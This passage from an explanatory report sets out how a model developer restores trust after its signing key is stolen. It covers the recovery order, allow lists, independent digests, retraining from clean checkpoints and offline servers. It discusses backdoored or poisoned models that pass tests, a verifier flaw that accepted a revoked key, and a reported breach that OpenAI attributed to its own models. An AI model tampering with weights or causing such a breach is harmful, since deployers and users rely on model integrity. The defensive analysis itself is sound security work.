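1. The developer stops all signing with the key and shuts the intruder out. Before cleaning any machine, it copies the logs and the weights as evidence.
2. It fixes the exposure window, which starts at the last moment when it can show that the key was safe.
3. It lists every signature it made, using the signing service's records, the public log and its release history.
4. It sends the connected servers an allow list with the digests of its thirteen manifests. They refuse to load anything else, even with a valid signature.
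5. It compares each model with digests or copies that independent parties have held since before day 10, and removes any model that fails from the allow list.
6. It creates a new key on a machine that the intruder never reached, and signs the models that passed.
7. It delivers the new public key or root certificate to all 400 servers by a route that doesn't depend on the old key.
8. When every server has the new anchor and the new signatures, it revokes the old key and removes it from every verifier.

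A signature remains valid if outside evidence shows it was made before the window. *Notarized Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to signed receipts for AI agents' actions. If the build server's logs go back only to day 10, the intruder may have arrived earlier, so the developer has to move the start of the window to an earlier date.

The list from step 3 can't include signatures that a thief made on another computer, so step 4 blocks every unknown digest instead of looking for bad ones. The allow list doesn't protect against a model that the intruder altered before the developer signed it, because it includes that model's digest. Only the comparison in step 5 can find such a model.

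When models arrive as loose files instead of container images, the program that downloads them has to enforce the allow list. Kliukovkin's design for this has two modes: one blocks models that fail the check, and the other only reports the failure and loads the model anyway. He warns that the report-only mode gives no protection, so the developer should use the blocking mode.

Servers must also discard saved results of earlier signature checks, since a file that passed on day 25 could be the thief's, and check their cached models again. On Kliukovkin's test machine, downloading a 140 GB model again and starting the server took 41 minutes, while rechecking the cached copy took about half as long. If all 400 servers ran a model of that size, fresh downloads would move 56 TB. Kliukovkin's download program also ran out of memory on the 140 GB model until he quadrupled its limit, a problem that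 is better to find in a drill than in an emergency.

### What happens if the order changes

| Mistake in the order | Result |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the build server before copying its logs | The developer may be unable to date the intrusion, and then has to distrust every signature the key ever made |
| Creating the new key before shutting the intruder out | The intruder can copy the new key too |
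| Blocking unknown digests before the list of signatures is complete | Servers refuse genuine models that are missing from the list |
| Signing again before comparing the weights | The new key vouches for any model the intruder altered |
| Retiring the old key before delivering the new anchor | Every server that restarts refuses all thirteen models |

Swapping steps 6 and 7 does little harm. A server that receives the new anchor early has nothing to verify with it yet, but the old signatures and the allow list still work.

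NHI Management Group, an industry site on machine identities, recommends revoking the certificate or trust anchor first, then reassessing the artefacts signed during the exposure. That order is safer for a developer whose servers have no allow list, since they would otherwise load a thief's file. With the allow list in place, a thief can't use the old key to load a new file onto the connected servers, so the developer can revoke it last.

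Other companies that use the models don't have the allow list. The developer should announce the compromise to them on day 40 and publish the digests as it confirms them, so that each company can decide whether to block the old key immediately.

### Digests recorded before the theft

A digest that somebody else recorded before day 10 is the most useful evidence the developer can have, because it doesn't depend on the stolen key. Customers can easily keep a digest of every model they download.

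The record must come from a place the intruder could not reach, so a digest on the build server is worthless here. Copies on ten mirror sites count as only one independent record if all ten sites copy automatically from the developer's page, since they would have copied an altered file too.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a malicious insider could alter it in between. If the developer signed at both points and an outside log holds both digests, a difference between them shows that the model changed between training and publication.

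The comparison has to include templates and configuration files. Publishers often edit these after signing, so some mismatches will be legitimate, but the developer can review the differences line by line.

The offline servers hold valuable evidence. A server that received a model on day 8 and has had no network contact since holds a copy that the intruder could not have changed remotely. The developer should read the server's digests before updating anything on it.

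### Thirteen separate decisions

The evidence in the scenario leads to different decisions for different models:

| Model | Signed | Evidence outside the intruder's reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Day 1 | Digest in a public log and in customers' records from before day 10 | Sign again if it matches |
| Five quantised copies | Days 3 to 5 | Digests in the public log from the same days | Sign again if they match |
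| Two fine-tuned versions | Day 6 | Digests in the public log from the same day | Sign again if they match |
| One fine-tuned version | Day 7 | Copy on an offline server since day 8 | Sign again if it matches |
| One quantised copy | Day 22 | None for the result, but earlier digests for all its inputs | Repeat the quantisation, then sign if it matches |
| Two fine-tuned versions | Days 15 and 30 | None for the result | Train again from the last good checkpoint |
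| Merge | Day 33 | None, and one parent is the version from day 15 | Merge again after retraining that parent |

If all the comparisons succeed, nine of the thirteen models need only a new signature. Their weights stay the same, so the servers download only a small signature file. Provenance records that contain the base model's digest remain correct, but they also need new signatures because the old key signed them.

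The developer can reproduce the quantised copy from day 22 bit for bit by repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did with published files. It can do the same for the fine-tuned versions only if it made their training exactly reproducible.

The order of these decisions matters for the merged model. If the developer rebuilt it from the suspect fine-tuned version of day 15, any tampering in that version would carry over into a newly signed model. Starting with the base model and then moving to the models derived from it avoids this.

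### Choosing the last good checkpoint

The last good checkpoint is the latest one with outside evidence from before the intrusion. If the checkpoints are numbered in order, the developer should restart from

$$k^* = \max \{\, k : t_{\text{evidence}}(k) < t_{\text{theft}} \,\}$$

Suppose training for the version signed on day 15 began on day 7, and the developer saved a checkpoint every evening and sent its digest to an outside log. The developer can restart from the day 9 checkpoint and repeat six of the eight days of training. If the log had received that digest only on day 12, the developer could not trust the checkpoint, because the intruder could have replaced the file before then.

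The version signed on day 30 began training on day 24, so all its checkpoints were saved during the exposure. Its last good checkpoint is therefore the base model.

To resume training from a checkpoint, the developer needs the optimiser's state and the position in the data as well as the weights. It also needs digests of the training data and code that were recorded before the compromise, because it could otherwise train clean weights on data that the intruder had poisoned.

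Test scores are a poor way to choose a checkpoint because one with a backdoor can still pass the tests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends retraining from "trusted baselines" and checking checkpoints against performance and fairness thresholds before they go live. Those checks help show whether the retrained model works, but the framework doesn't explain how to establish that a baseline can be trusted.

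### The forty offline servers

The offline servers can't receive the allow list, so they keep accepting the old key until a technician visits. A thief can reach them only through somebody who carries a file in, so the developer should suspend all model updates on them from day 40. At ten visits a day, a technician needs four days to reach them all. On each visit, the technician reads the digests of the installed models, installs the allow list and the new anchor, and copies over the new signatures. The technician should confirm the new anchor's digest by a separate route, such as a printed copy.

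Removing the old key is easy to get wrong. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that delivers signed packs of documents to a small offline computer. Its first version checked the signature against every trusted key, but checked only whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. It therefore accepted a manifest signed with the revoked key but labelled with the current key's name. The researchers found the flaw during a review, corrected it and repeated their security tests.

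Before destroying the old key, the developer can test for the same flaw by using that key to sign a harmless file labelled with the new key's name. Deleting the old key from each server's trust store, rather than just marking it as revoked, would also prevent this attack. The corrected system accepts only packs with a higher sequence number than the last, and a similar rule would stop anyone from reinstalling an old configuration that still contained the stolen key.

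### Keeping a suspect model running

Until the comparison is finished, the developer has to decide whether to keep each model in service. Suppose the checks on one model take two days. An outage of that length would cost $100,000, and a malicious model could do $5 million of damage in the same time. Switching the model off is the cheaper choice if the chance $p$ that the intruder altered it satisfies

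$$p > \frac{100{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 2\%$$

Nobody can measure $p$ precisely, but it differs greatly between servers. If a server loaded its model before day 10 and has not restarted, the weights in its memory predate the intrusion. The developer should leave it running, because a restart would reload the files from disk. It is much harder to justify trusting a fine-tuned version from day 30 with no outside evidence. Two days of normal answers would prove little, because a backdoor may stay inactive until it is triggered.

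The developer can also reduce the possible damage. A model that reads customers' files and sends emails could do much more harm than one that only summarises public documents. Removing the first model's tools might lower the potential loss from $5 million to $200,000, which would raise the break-even point to 50%. The Coalition for Secure AI lists disabling tools as a containment step for AI agents, and suggests switching to a safe earlier snapshot. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) favours isolating the problematic components to limit the effect on the business.

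In the scenario, switching to an earlier version is usually the best choice, because nine of the models probably have good evidence behind them. The base model could replace the two doubtful fine-tuned versions for a few days, with somewhat worse answers. Keeping a suspect model is easiest to justify where no substitute exists and an outage would itself endanger people, for example in a hospital.

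Somebody needs the authority to decide quickly whether to take the model offline. In the Coalition's sample table of responsibilities, engineers take it offline, the incident commander is accountable, and the legal team advises.

### Hugging Face's breach of July 2026

A hub faces the same problem with files that other people made. On 16 July, Hugging Face stated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are user applications hosted on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were behind the breach.

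The difference in wording matters because finding no evidence of tampering is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Hugging Face did not explain why it made the weaker claim about models. One likely reason is that a company can compare its own software with its source code and build records, whereas most models on the hub have no developer signature to check against.

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. These steps help publishers, since someone with a stolen token might upload files in their name. They don't help people who only download models check what they received, but anyone who had saved a file's digest before the breach could compare it with the digest of the current file.

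The developer in the scenario also could not treat a hub's stored copy as independent evidence if the hub was itself breached between day 10 and day 40.

### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* covers all kinds of cryptographic keys, and its keywords include compromise and trust anchors. NIST has published a draft of the sixth revision.

Government guidance on AI concentrates on the supply chain. Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* reports that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advice on protecting AI data. The advice came out in May 2025 and contains ten recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It is relevant to the scenario mainly because the developer needs clean data for retraining.

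In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains together with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the agencies tell organisations to keep a registry of verified model versions and to use hashes and digital signatures. Such a registry would supply the evidence for step 5, as long as the developer keeps a copy where an intruder on the build server can't change it.

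CoSAI's guidance comes closest to covering how to restore trust in deployed models after a key compromise. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced CoSAI's papers on model signing and incident response together. The signing paper warns of leaked keys but gives no steps for the central case, a developer whose long-lived key has already leaked.

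The incident response framework tells organisations to revoke leaked keys and keep copies of the weights as evidence, but its workflow does not cover which old signatures to keep or how to re-sign derivatives. Its six sample playbooks deal with poisoned data, prompt injection, attacks on an AI system's memory and the theft of cloud credentials, but not the theft of a signing key.

The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends playbooks for disabling registries, revoking keys, rolling back models and rebuilding from clean data, but doesn't specify their order.

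Publishers' instructions have a similar gap. NVIDIA's description of how it signs its catalogue does not mention revocation. Users download the certificate from the catalogue, so NVIDIA could quickly distribute a replacement if its key were stolen, but an intruder could distribute their own certificate the same way.
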